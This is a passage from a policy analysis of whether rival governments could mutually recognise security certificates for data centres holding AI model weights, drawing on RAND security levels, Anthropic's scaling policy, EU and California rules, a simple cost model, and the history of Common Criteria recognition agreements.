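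The company itself plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), to pursue ambitious research into defences against the best-resourced attackers, and to keep complete logs of its AI development work. None of these plans commits it to reaching a RAND level.

Earlier versions of the policy were firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful company that fell behind would leave the lead to less careful ones. Governments could address this problem by recognising each other's certificates. If country A could see that companies in country B had reached SL4, the argument against requiring SL4 in A would be weaker.

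The policy also narrows what SL4 should mean, because Anthropic would base the requirements on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. At Larch Hill, A would no longer have to convince B that B's own spies could not get in. But A would be relying on B not to steal the weights, and could not verify that it hadn't. A site that both countries rated SL4 might be vulnerable to the attacker A fears most.

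#### Why ASL-3 is not SL3

The labels SL3 and ASL-3 are easy to confuse. SL3 covers disloyal employees, but Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders under a state's control. Anthropic added the exclusion for sophisticated insiders in May 2025 by amending a footnote, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). It reasoned that the dangers ASL-3 addressed were more likely to come from users bypassing a model's safeguards than from employees stealing the weights.

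That may have been a sensible decision about the company's own risks, but it shows foreign governments that a tier can cover less without changing its name. Anthropic also issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. An agreement that accepted "ASL-3" would need to specify which version of the policy applies and what happens when the company changes it.

Anthropic published a fairly concrete, non-binding list of planned ASL-3 controls in October 2024. It included approval by several people before anyone could access the weights, outside teams that simulate attacks, and fake weights that raise an alarm if an intruder accesses them. An auditor could check much of this. In its current policy, Anthropic rejects such lists for future models as "overly rigid" and says a developer should instead make a strong argument that its security is good enough against the relevant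 attackers.

An argument can take account of a site's peculiarities, which a list cannot, but it is much harder to recognise across a border. Anthropic acknowledges that parties may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and suggests that countries harmonise their standards of evidence. Until they do, B would have to reconsider the whole argument each time and would gain little from a certificate.

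#### What evidence Anthropic offers

Anthropic promises to publish a report on risks every three to six months, including its security measures and how well they work. It may remove sensitive details from the published version. If a model can automate AI research and the removals are extensive, at least one outside reviewer must read a fuller version and comment publicly. Neither the reviewer nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, with the approval of the trust that helps govern the company.

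These safeguards fall well short of a security evaluation. The policy asks for reviewers with experience testing models for dangerous capabilities, but does not mention experience auditing data centres. Reviewers assess the report and its reasoning, but they don't have to visit a site or try to break in. They must also keep details such as a model's size confidential, and B would need the size to judge a limit on outgoing data. Roughly once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether they worked.

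### Laws and official codes

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks the law. Because the law sets no required level of security and each company writes its own framework, two developers can both comply while aiming to stop very different attackers.

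The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each signatory to the chapter on safety and security must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. That resembles RAND's OC3, although the company defines the goal itself. The code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

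The code also lists measures, including a register of every device and location that stores the weights. Such a register would address B's worry about copies outside Larch Hill. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same objectives, so a signatory could offer a foreign certificate as evidence that its measures do so. The European AI Office, which oversees the commitments, would then have to decide how far to rely on the certificate.

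### Common ground and differences

| Text | What sets the level | Evidence | Who checks | Role for a foreign certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 standard, version 0.1, by Thiergart and colleagues | RAND's OC5 attacker, with a partial list of controls | Controls in place; tests of whether data can escape | The company's own security officer, for buildings | None in the draft; many entries depend on US standards |
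| Draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson | No certifiable level; an analysis of threats | Proposes continuous records | Voluntary guidance, so nobody has to | None |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, by Anthropic | ASL-3 as the company's plan; SL4 as a recommendation for the industry | A reasoned argument in regular reports | Company leaders; outside reviewers in some cases | None, though it urges countries to harmonise evidence |
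| EU Code of Practice | Attackers that the company names, with required minimum groups | Documents on goals and measures | The European AI Office | Possible supporting evidence |
| California's SB 53 | The company's published framework | The framework and conduct that matches it | The state attorney general | None that would replace the framework |

The texts overlap a fair amount in the threats they cover. The SL5 standard, the EU code and California's law all treat insiders as a threat alongside outside hackers. The SL5 standard also limits outgoing data, which Guo and Tomlinson mention as an option for high-security sites. A rival government could probably accept all of this easily, because it follows from the size of the weights and the number of people who work near them.

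The texts differ on what should count as proof of security. The SL5 Task Force is making its list of controls more exact, while Anthropic has replaced such lists, for future models, with arguments that its security is adequate. California accepts a company's own plan, and the EU asks the company to name the attackers it is defending against and justify its measures. Rival countries would find exact lists easier to check, but a site that passes one may still be insecure.

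None of the five texts sets up a certificate that another government could recognise. A and B could borrow the technical requirements, but they would have to create laboratories, certification bodies and rules for accepting each other's results. The SL5 standard comes closest to something they could use. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for running models at that level, but it doesn't set up a certification scheme.

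A text that requires or recommends a measure also doesn't show that companies have adopted it. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues found that the AI chips then on sale did not yet meet SL5. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the protection that keeps the host computer out of the chip's memory depended on the main processor. Commercial designs were also not meant to withstand physical attacks. If A had made the standard law that month, Larch Hill would have had to use chips it could not yet buy.

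## Theory: when a state gains by accepting a rival's certificate

B has to choose between accepting A's certificate for Larch Hill and insisting on its own inspection, however good the standard is. The choice depends on what an inspection would cost and how much B would lose by trusting a bad certificate. Simple arithmetic suggests that accepting the certificate often makes sense at low tiers but rarely at high ones.

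### The cost of checking and the risk of error

Checking costs B an amount c, which covers the inspectors, their equipment and whatever A demands in return, such as visits to B's own data centres. B saves c by accepting the certificate, but with probability p the certificate is wrong, meaning that Larch Hill falls short of its tier, and B then suffers an average loss of L. B gains by accepting when pL is less than c, or equivalently when p is less than c/L.

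L equals the harm a theft would do to B, multiplied by the chance that a thief exploits the weakness before the certificate expires. It is an average because many weak sites never lose their weights. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | SL2 certificate | SL4 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking, c | $2 million | $40 million |
| Harm to B from a theft | $100 million | $20 billion |
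| Chance of a theft if the site is weak | 20% | 10% |
| Average loss, L | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Chance that the certificate is wrong, p | 5% | 20% |
| Expected loss from accepting, pL | $1 million | $400 million |
| Value of p below which accepting pays, c/L | 10% | 2% |

At SL2, B saves $2 million by accepting and expects to lose $1 million, so it should accept. At SL4, B would save $40 million but expect to lose $400 million, so it should refuse. It should refuse even if SL4 certificates were as reliable as SL2 ones, because it would still expect to lose $100 million. The result depends on L growing faster than c from one tier to the next. That seems likely, since a better-defended site takes longer to inspect, but a stolen leading model could do vastly more damage than a minor one.

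This comparison assumes that B's inspectors would find every failing. At SL4, escorts might keep them out of sensitive areas and make them leave their instruments outside the building. If they found only one failing in twenty, a $40 million inspection would prevent $20 million of expected loss. Accepting the certificate would then be cheaper than inspecting, even though the certificate would be no more reliable than before. B might do better to do neither and treat Larch Hill as insecure.

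### Making false certificates unprofitable

A wrong certificate can be an honest mistake or a lie. If A would lie whenever it expected to get away with it, B has to make lying unprofitable. Suppose A gains g from a false certificate and loses s if B finds out, which happens with probability q. A does better to tell the truth when q times s is greater than g.

Suppose a false SL2 certificate would save A's side $5 million in security measures, while discovery would cost it $100 million, mainly because B would stop recognising any of A's certificates. A chance of discovery just above 5 per cent would deter A. If B's inspectors spot 80 per cent of the false certificates at the sites they visit, visiting about one in sixteen sites, chosen at random, would be enough.

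At SL4, A might gain $200 million from a false certificate and lose $1 billion if it were discovered, so the chance of discovery would have to exceed 20 per cent to deter A. Inspectors under tight restrictions might spot only 30 per cent of the false certificates at the sites they visit, so they would have to visit more than two sites in three. Recognition would then save B very little. Random visits also do not deter honest mistakes.

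B could learn something about p from the sites that A turns down. Suppose 100 sites apply and 30 are weak. If A's certification body passes all the good sites and six of the weak ones, 6 of its 76 certificates are wrong, or about 8 per cent. If it passes every site, 30 per cent are wrong, and B learns nothing new from a certificate. B should therefore ask for A's record of refusals, although A could invent some.

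*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) names two common ways certification fails. Organisations may display the label without doing much of what it requires, or they may meet the requirements and still not achieve the programme's goal. A bigger penalty would discourage a company from switching off controls after the auditors leave, but it would not improve a list of required controls that was inadequate from the start.

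### Who the thief is

How much B would lose from a theft depends on who commits it. If criminals or a third state copied the model, they could run it outside both A's laws and any restrictions that A and B had agreed, so A and B share an interest in preventing such thefts. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, think that the great powers agree less about AI than about nuclear weapons, where the states that have them all want to stop others from getting them. On theft by outsiders, though, two leading AI powers are in much the same position as those nuclear states, because both already have powerful models and would be less safe if a criminal gang had one too.

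B would gain if its own intelligence service stole A's model, and it might value that chance more than it feared theft by anyone else. B would therefore like A's data centres to keep out everyone except B's own spies. A has the same incentive with B's models and data centres.

Certificates can also help thieves choose a target. A public register that listed Larch Hill at SL3 would reveal that the building held something worth stealing and that its defences weren't designed to stop a state. A and B could keep the register confidential, but then third countries would get no reassurance from it, and B's intelligence service would still have a list of A's most valuable sites.

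### When the rival is the attacker

At SL4 and SL5, B is probably one of the attackers that Larch Hill must keep out, so A can't tell much about the site's security from B's response to a certificate. B might accept an SL5 certificate because its experts consider the site secure, or because they know a way in and don't want A to look for it. B might refuse the certificate because it has found a flaw, or because it hopes to get its inspectors inside.

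The network diagrams, guard rotas and alarm thresholds that would convince B would also help it plan a break-in. Evidence of a hardware limit on outgoing data is safer to share, because the limit works just as well when the attacker knows about it. Fake weights that trigger an alarm, however, are useless once B knows which files are fake. A site needs both defences, but B could confirm only the limit, because A must keep secret which files are fake. This matters less at SL2 and SL3, because those tiers are not designed to stop B, and B can get much of the relevant knowledge from published standards.

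B could also help A without giving its reasons. Trager and colleagues suggest that an international body could consider a standard that a state recommends without explaining the technical reason for it. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began to consider intelligence from governments, while protecting their sources, after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq. They admit that an unexplained recommendation may persuade fewer people. Between rivals, it could also arouse suspicion. If B asked A to reroute a cable at Larch Hill without saying why, A would have to consider whether B was trying to create a weakness in the site's security.

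Leaving B out of the definition, as Anthropic would do for members of a credible safety regime, only partly solves this problem. Defences that stop one leading state will often stop another, so A would still have to reveal much the same information to prove that its defences work. If this reasoning is right, B could sensibly rely on a certificate alone only up to about SL3.

### Managed mutual recognition

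Trading partners have long faced a milder version of B's choice, and they have rarely relied on trust alone. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, call mutual recognition "managed" because it always comes with conditions. Governments first assess whether their systems are compatible. Once the agreement is in force, officials from both sides monitor it so that neither country can quietly lower its requirements.

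Nicolaidis and Shaffer separate the rules from the work of checking that a product meets them. Two countries can adopt common rules, accept each other's rules as equivalent, or keep different rules and let the exporter's auditors check products against the importer's. The last option may appeal to rivals because A's auditors could certify Larch Hill against B's standard without either government changing its own, but it has a poor record even among friendly countries. In 2004 the European Commission reviewed its agreements of this type, particularly the one signed with the United States in 1997, and concluded that recognising each other's checks without aligning standards had proved unattainable. A and B would therefore do better to agree on a standard first.

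The 1997 agreement also shows how a sceptical partner can obtain changes. European officials doubted that US regulators could guarantee the competence of American testing bodies, many of them private, so NIST set up a new programme to oversee them. The Europeans also insisted that governments make the final commitments, even where private bodies did the work. B could ask the same of A, so that A's government, and not only a laboratory, would be responsible for a bad certificate for Larch Hill.

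The main objection to using this approach for weights is that it relies on trade. Companies that want to sell abroad push governments to sign recognition agreements and carry them out. Nicolaidis and Shaffer give the example of the electrical safety part of the 1997 agreement, which was harder to put into practice because no American group pressed for it. Dissatisfied businesses and consumers also supply most of the information that governments use to challenge an agreement that works badly.

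Neither force would apply at Larch Hill. Nobody in B wants to buy the weights, so B's companies have little reason to lobby for recognition. Nobody in B would notice a security failure as they would a faulty product, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. A and B would have to write substitutes into their agreement, such as a duty to report every suspected theft, certificates that expire quickly, and a right to suspend recognition at once. Even then, B would depend on A to report thefts that A would prefer to hide.

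### Certifying governments instead of sites

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would develop minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had written them into law and could enforce them. In one version, national regulators would license large models, the companies that train them, and data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 specialised chips. To get a licence, companies would have to show that their systems were secure. A's regulator would examine Larch Hill, and the international auditors would examine the regulator.

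Civil aviation is part of the model for this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines and airports. If the US aviation authority finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can ban that country's airlines from flying to the United States. Chinese law recognises foreign pilots' licences and airworthiness certificates if the foreign requirements at least meet ICAO's minimum. So China is already willing to accept a rival regulator's certificates when both countries work to an international standard.

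But failures in aviation are much easier to see. In 2015 an airliner crashed soon after taking off from Sharm el Sheikh in Egypt, and the United Kingdom stopped flights to and from the city. A regulator that misses a stolen copy of a model may face no such consequences for years, if ever.

Trager and colleagues would enforce the standards by restricting access to markets. Participating countries would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country might have to write these restrictions into its own law before it could be certified, so that punishing offenders would be the default and wouldn't require new political will each time. In the earlier arithmetic, this raises s, the penalty A faces for a false certificate.

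The threat would be weaker between the United States and China, because Washington already restricts chip sales for other reasons. Its latest restrictions also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trager and colleagues think certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for chip exports. If Beijing expects to be denied the best chips whatever it does, it gains little from certification and risks little by cheating.

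The main objection to the proposal, which Trager and colleagues raise themselves, is espionage. Some governments might use monitoring to learn what a rival's best companies can do. Leaving inspections to national regulators reduces this risk, but setting the standards could still spread secrets. For example, a rule might apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. As algorithms improve, developers can build an equally capable model with less computing, so the people who set the threshold need to know how efficient the best algorithms are.

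The solution to the espionage problem also gives B less of what it wants. Auditors could establish that A's regulator has enough staff, adequate legal powers and a record of penalising companies, but not that it would stand up to its own government over the country's most important model. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence.

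### Published models and imitation

Both approaches assume that protecting the weights keeps others from getting a model's abilities, at least for a while. Leading Chinese companies often publish their weights, and the best published models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a certificate for Larch Hill may protect only a short lead. If anyone will be able to download a comparable model in eight months, a thief who steals the weights today gets those abilities about eight months early.

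This makes certificates both easier to accept and less valuable. In the SL4 example, suppose that published models reduced L from $2 billion to $150 million. With p still at 20 per cent, the expected loss would be $30 million, which is less than the $40 million cost of checking. B should therefore accept the certificate, but only because a theft would no longer matter much.

Publishing model weights also makes recognition one-sided. A country whose companies publish most of their best models has few weights to certify, so it would mainly recognise the other side's certificates. It would still have some reason to take part, since its companies must protect each model until release and may keep others private.

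Even perfect SL5 protection would not stop distillation, in which a developer imitates a stronger model by training its own on the stronger model's outputs. The developer doesn't need the weights and can collect the outputs as an ordinary customer. In section 3's example, a limit that kept thieves from copying Larch Hill's weights in under two years still allowed out about 20,000 tokens of text per second. A customer who received 1 per cent of that would collect about 17 million tokens a day. The imitator would still need chips and a model of its own to train, and the result might not match the original.

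Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. The Next Web reported in September that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials had defended the practice in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters. An agreement on weight security would therefore have to specify whether it covered distillation. If it did, auditors would need to examine a company's customer accounts as well as its building. If it didn't, Washington might be recognising Chinese certificates while accusing Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation.

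### The 2026 dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The talks between the United States and China have not gone nearly this far. In September the two governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, along with the channel for incidents. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese government's English text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it "AI". The difference is harmless in a promise to talk, but officials could not certify a site against two texts that differed over what they covered.

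The channel remains vague. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. If the governments counted the theft of weights as an incident, the channel could provide some of the feedback that a recognition agreement would otherwise lack.

Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". That seems to rule out American support for anything like the International AI Organization, but not obviously for a bilateral agreement in which each country keeps its own certification body.

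Before the November summit, Bessent described the planned talks on testing models as an exchange of "best practices" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne).

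In an exchange on testing practice, each government can learn how the other tests models and still carry on testing its own. This falls short of recognition because neither has to accept the other's results or give up an inspection, so neither saves c or takes on the risk of a wrong certificate. Testing what a model can do also differs from testing whether a data centre can keep its weights secure. The exchange could still make later recognition easier, since Nicolaidis and Shaffer argue that officials are more likely to trust procedures they know well. But B would learn little from familiarity with A's testers about whether A would issue a false certificate when the stakes were high.

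### Predictions

If this account of B's choice is roughly right, the history of other security agreements should show several patterns.

- Governments should recognise each other's certificates only up to fairly low tiers, even when they are allies. The CCRA's members have already lowered their recognition limit, but this supports the prediction only if they did so because they doubted one another's high-tier certificates.
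- Recognition should work better where outsiders can discover a wrong certificate. Agreements on products that any buyer can test should outlast agreements on closed sites, and a long-lived agreement on secret sites without independent checks would count against the model.
- Governments that distrust each other should argue mostly about who does the checking. If their disputes usually end once they adopt a common standard, the model puts too much weight on false certificates.
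- At high tiers, rivals should insist on evidence they can check for themselves, such as measurements from jointly approved instruments or signed reports from chips. The clearest counterexample would be a government that accepted a rival's certificate for a top-tier site with no checks of its own.

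## The treaty record: Common Criteria recognition since 1998

Friendly governments have accepted each other's security certificates for IT products since the late 1990s. If recognition stops at fairly low tiers, their agreements should show it. The agreements are good evidence of what governments were willing to accept, but not of whether the products were secure, because every member can honour a certificate for a chip that later turns out to have a serious flaw.

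### From the Orange Book to one standard

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense wrote the first influential standard for judging computer security, known as the Orange Book. It described what a system needed before it could handle classified information, and graded systems from D up to A1. Each grade required both a set of security functions and a depth of examination, so a product with few security functions could not earn a high grade however closely evaluators examined it.

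France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published their own criteria, called ITSEC, in May 1990, according to National Board of Trade Sweden's *The Cyber Effect* (2018), a government study of security rules and trade. ITSEC graded the depth of a product's examination separately from its security functions. The United States and Canada each had their own criteria, so a company selling the same firewall in the United States, Canada and Germany could face three evaluations. The Common Criteria, first issued in 1996, combined the European, American and Canadian criteria (NATO's *Best Practice & Common Criteria* gives this history).

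Vendors wanted to pay for one evaluation instead of several, and governments wanted more evaluated products to choose from. Evaluations were still slow under a single standard. CCEVS's *Products and Protection Profiles in Evaluation* lists 81 under way in the American certification scheme in January 2009. The evaluation of an Alcatel-Lucent firewall began in June 2008 and was due to finish in April 2009, but the forecast had already slipped to the end of June. Repeating a year's work in every country would have been hard to justify, so governments also needed to accept each other's results.

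### What evaluators do at each level

An evaluation starts with a security target, a document in which the vendor lists the protections it claims and defines the part of the product that evaluators will examine. The Evaluation Assurance Level sets how deeply they examine it. The standard, which ISO publishes, gives each level a name.

| Level | Name | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Tests of whether the product behaves as its documents describe |
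| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The developer's outline design and test records |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Checks on how the developer protects its own site |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The detailed design and source code |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | A design written in structured notation |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of the security rules; the hardest attack tests |
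| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A mathematical description of the design itself |

At EAL2 the evaluator reads the manuals, a description of the product's interfaces and an outline of how its main parts fit together. The evaluator also reruns a sample of the developer's tests, adds new ones, searches public sources for known weaknesses and tries to exploit any that might apply. The product must withstand an attacker with "basic" attack potential, the lowest of the standard's four grades. None of this requires the source code, so a government that doubted the result could repeat much of the work.

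At EAL4 the evaluator also reads the detailed design and at least part of the source code. The evaluator checks, usually by visiting the site, how the developer tracks changes and protects the place where it builds the product. The assumed attacker is one grade stronger, with "enhanced-basic" potential. To repeat the evaluation, a government would need the vendor's source code and another visit.

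EAL4 is unrelated to RAND's SL4. A product can pass at EAL4 after withstanding the second-weakest grade of attacker, which is far weaker than the state operations that define SL4. Governments that recognised certificates up to EAL4 were therefore not relying on each other to confirm that a product could stop a state. In the United States, the government's own experts, at the NSA, took part only from EAL5 upward, according to *IEC 15408*, an encyclopedia article on the standard.

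National Board of Trade Sweden and the Indian government's scheme, Common Criteria India, both warn that a higher level does not always mean a safer product. A vendor could leave a firewall's remote-control software out of the security target, have the rest evaluated at EAL4, and advertise that level without mentioning the omission.

### The arrangement of 2000

National Board of Trade Sweden dates the first version of the CCRA to 1998. The version in Common Criteria (2000) took effect on 23 May 2000, with participants from thirteen countries: ten NATO members, plus Australia, Finland and New Zealand.

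The participants are government agencies. Those from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States included the national signals intelligence agency or a branch of it, so the bodies accepting foreign certificates were part of organisations that also break into foreign systems. A and B would be in the same position at Larch Hill, but unlike A and B, those five countries had shared intelligence for decades.

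#### Issuing and accepting

Some members authorise certificates, which all the others plan to recognise. Other members accept foreign certificates but authorise none of their own, so a country can join without having a laboratory. The text allows both public and private certification bodies to issue certificates, but only governments can recognise them, because recognition involves commitments that only governments can make.

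Before a new certification body can issue recognised certificates, every existing member has to agree. The procedure includes a "shadow certification", in which the other members' experts observe the body's work. They should then reassess it at least every five years, under an article titled "Voluntary Periodic Assessments". Between assessments, each certification body monitors its own country's laboratories.

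This was light oversight even for firewalls. At Larch Hill, five years could be longer than the working life of the chips. A could appoint a new head of its certification body, replace half the evaluators and certify two generations of data centres before B's experts came back. B would need much more frequent visits, or the right to demand one when it suspected a problem.

#### The exception for secrets

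A member may refuse to recognise a certificate if doing so would conflict with national, international or European law. It may also refuse when it is considering the product for an application that protects classified information, or information with an equivalent official marking. The second refusal applies only to that application. For example, a ministry could reject a foreign-certified firewall for its secret network and still have to recognise the same certificate for its press office.

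Europe's separate agreement at the time (SOG-IS, 1999) had much the same exception, under which a member had no obligation to recognise a certificate for such an application. The CCRA's drafters also expected members to handle some sensitive government systems under separate agreements between fewer countries.

So even close allies kept their most sensitive systems out of general recognition. If A and B copied this exception, it could leave their agreement covering very little, since either government might classify the weights of its strongest model or require an equivalent marking. To prevent this, they would have to drop the exception or limit it to a short list of sites that both had seen.

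#### An agreement that nobody can enforce

The CCRA has no binding effect in national or international law, so it is not a treaty in the legal sense. Members promise not to try to enforce it in any court. They "plan to" recognise certificates and "should" carry out assessments. A certificate is not a warranty, and a member that recognises one does not guarantee the product or oblige anyone to buy it.

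Members are supposed to settle disagreements by talking, first with each other and then in the Management Committee, where every member has a seat. If that fails, a member may stop recognising the disputed certificates and notify the committee. Any member can leave by writing to the others.

Members have used this freedom with little disruption, as Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025) page records. Singapore left in June 2015 because it could not give its programme the resources it thought necessary. It returned a year later as a consumer and began authorising certificates in 2019. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019, citing limited demand and the declining relevance of evaluating individual products, but continued to recognise other members' certificates. New Zealand also became a consumer, to reflect its small share of the work.

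None of these countries blamed another member's bad certificates. There may have been few serious disputes, or members may have settled them in private. Either way, the penalties available to members were mild. In the earlier arithmetic, s is A's loss from being caught with a false certificate. Under rules like these, s would be small unless A and B made something valuable depend on recognition.

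A non-binding arrangement does have an advantage for rivals. B could accept A's certificates without passing a law, and stop as soon as it found a problem. A legally binding agreement would be harder to leave, but it would also be harder to get both governments to sign, and neither would probably let any court rule on the security of its best model.

### Why the limit fell

The 2000 arrangement recognised certificates up to EAL4. Under a revised arrangement, which 26 governments ratified on 8 September 2014, recognition of product certificates can extend to requirements up to EAL4 if evaluators used a collaborative protection profile, but otherwise stops at EAL2. In both cases it also covers flaw remediation, the developer's procedures for handling and fixing reported flaws.

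A protection profile is a shared list of security requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. An international group of governments, vendors and laboratories writes each collaborative profile, along with supporting documents that specify what evaluators should test. The Management Committee must endorse the group. Evaluators then hold every firewall to the same requirements, whatever its vendor would have preferred to put in a security target.

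#### The members' reasons

The change began with a meeting in Paris in September 2012. According to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), members wanted profiles that several countries could use when buying products, and all of them agreed that collaborative profiles would help make results repeatable and comparable. The 2014 announcement adds that members wanted to raise the general security of certified products without making them much more expensive or delaying their release.

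Vendors had been complaining for some time. An industry discussion paper, *Common Criteria – Embrace, Reform, Extend* (2011), reported criticism that laboratories often reached inconsistent results and that even a minor product change could require a costly new certification. It also said that vendors had used security targets to set very specific limits on what evaluators should examine, which confused customers and weakened mutual recognition.

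This partly supports the prediction that governments accept only low tiers, since members had reason to doubt that EAL4 meant the same thing in every laboratory. But cost also mattered, and neither the vision statement nor the 2014 announcement accuses a member of dishonesty. The evidence concerns honest differences in judgement, which are only part of p, the chance that a certificate is wrong.

Members also lowered the limit only where they had no shared profile. Where they had one, they were still willing to recognise results up to EAL4. Agreeing on exact tests apparently reduced how much members needed to trust each other's evaluators. Such tests might not do the same for governments that suspect each other of lying, because someone still has to report the results truthfully.

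#### The American part

The United States had begun to move from assurance levels (EALs) to protection profiles before the Paris meeting. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead*, a vendor's account, dates the change to October 2009. It gives much the same reason as the industry paper, that vendors chose a narrow part of the product for evaluation and then advertised a high level. According to Black Box, another vendor, the American scheme stopped accepting EAL-based evaluations in 2013.

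The American scheme had therefore abandoned an approach in its own evaluations while the United States was still committed to recognising certificates based on it, up to EAL4. The 2014 text came much closer to American practice. This sequence suggests American influence, but not that Washington imposed the result, because every member had to agree to change the arrangement and other governments had the same complaints about comparability.

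Even with profiles, evaluations could still be too narrow. atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12* explains that in February 2025 the American scheme began requiring a profile to include a product's "core functionality", meaning the main purpose for which the vendor markets it. A profile for data centres would need a similar requirement. Otherwise Larch Hill could obtain a valid certificate that covered its gates, cameras and visitor logs but not the servers holding the weights.

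#### Objections

Two countries disagreed with limiting recognition to EAL2 for evaluations without a collaborative profile. The Management Committee did not name them or give their reasons in its statement. One obvious objection is that the change made some existing evaluations less useful abroad. A vendor could still have its product evaluated at EAL4, but without a collaborative profile other members would recognise the result only up to EAL2. BSI, the German security agency, applies this rule to any components above the limit, according to its *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*.

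If a government still wanted deeper assurance, it might require a further evaluation of its own, and vendors would again have to pay for several evaluations. Sweden's National Board of Trade found in 2018 that countries added national requirements to the international standard. Its examples of possible trade barriers include national encryption standards, in-country testing and demands to see source code.

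Profiles also take time to write. The first collaborative ones appeared in February 2015, more than two years after the Paris meeting. Some had not yet been certified as complying with the Common Criteria, so mutual recognition did not cover them, according to Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*. To ease the change, members kept applying the old limit to renewals and updates of older certificates until September 2017.

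The lesson for A and B is probably to start with equipment. A profile for the device that limits how fast data leaves Larch Hill could be short, because the device has one main function. A profile for the whole site would be far longer and go out of date sooner.

### Europe's smaller circle

European governments went further among themselves, in an agreement named after SOG-IS, a group of senior officials that grew out of a 1992 EU Council decision. National Board of Trade Sweden counted 15 members of the agreement in 2018. Only countries in the EU or the European Free Trade Association may join, and members do not recognise certificates from non-members.

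The SOG-IS (2010) text has articles on membership, scope, exceptions and conditions for recognition, much like the CCRA, but its limits differ. SOG-IS typically recognised certificates up to EAL4, and went higher only in particular technical domains (Viou, 2026). The two domains are smart cards and similar chips, and hardware in secure boxes, such as the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours.

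Even within this small group, few members could issue certificates at the highest levels. According to BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*, members at first recognised only the certification bodies of France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom for the smart-card domain. The same four countries had published ITSEC twenty years earlier.

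A German identity card shows what the smaller group added. Evaluators examined it at EAL4 but used the standard's toughest vulnerability analysis, which tests a product against attackers with "high" potential. The certificate, from BSI (2011), carries the CCRA's mark only "for components up to EAL 4". Other CCRA members were therefore not committed to accepting the result of that analysis, which would matter most to a government issuing identity cards.

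Closer cooperation made the European system somewhat less open. National Board of Trade Sweden notes that Europe's supporting documents, which tell evaluators how to treat a type of product, did not always come from an open process. This may be justified, because a public guide to the latest attacks on smart cards would also help criminals. But it is a poor model for rivals, who would be reluctant to share what they know about attacks.

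#### Recognition of sites

Europe also has a precedent for certifying sites. A smart card is only as safe as the factory that loads its secret keys, so evaluators visit the sites where companies design and make it. One site may produce several products, and repeating the audit for each product in each country would be wasteful.

According to TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?*, site certificates were never a formal part of SOG-IS, but for more than a decade a working-level agreement let the Dutch, French, German and Spanish authorities reuse site audits. TrustCB sells certification and has an interest in showing that the practice continues, but its account is plausible because reusing audits saved all four authorities work.

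This arrangement comes closer to Larch Hill than anything in the CCRA, because the auditors examine a working site. It also suggests that officials can cooperate more than the legal text provides for. But it involved four friendly countries whose authorities already worked together. Company engineers also had a commercial reason to admit the auditors, because they could not sell their chips without an acceptable site.

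#### From SOG-IS to EUCC

The EU has since turned the European approach into law. Its certification scheme, EUCC, builds on the SOG-IS agreement and its procedures, according to the European Commission's regulation. Recognition is now a legal obligation for EU countries rather than just an intention.

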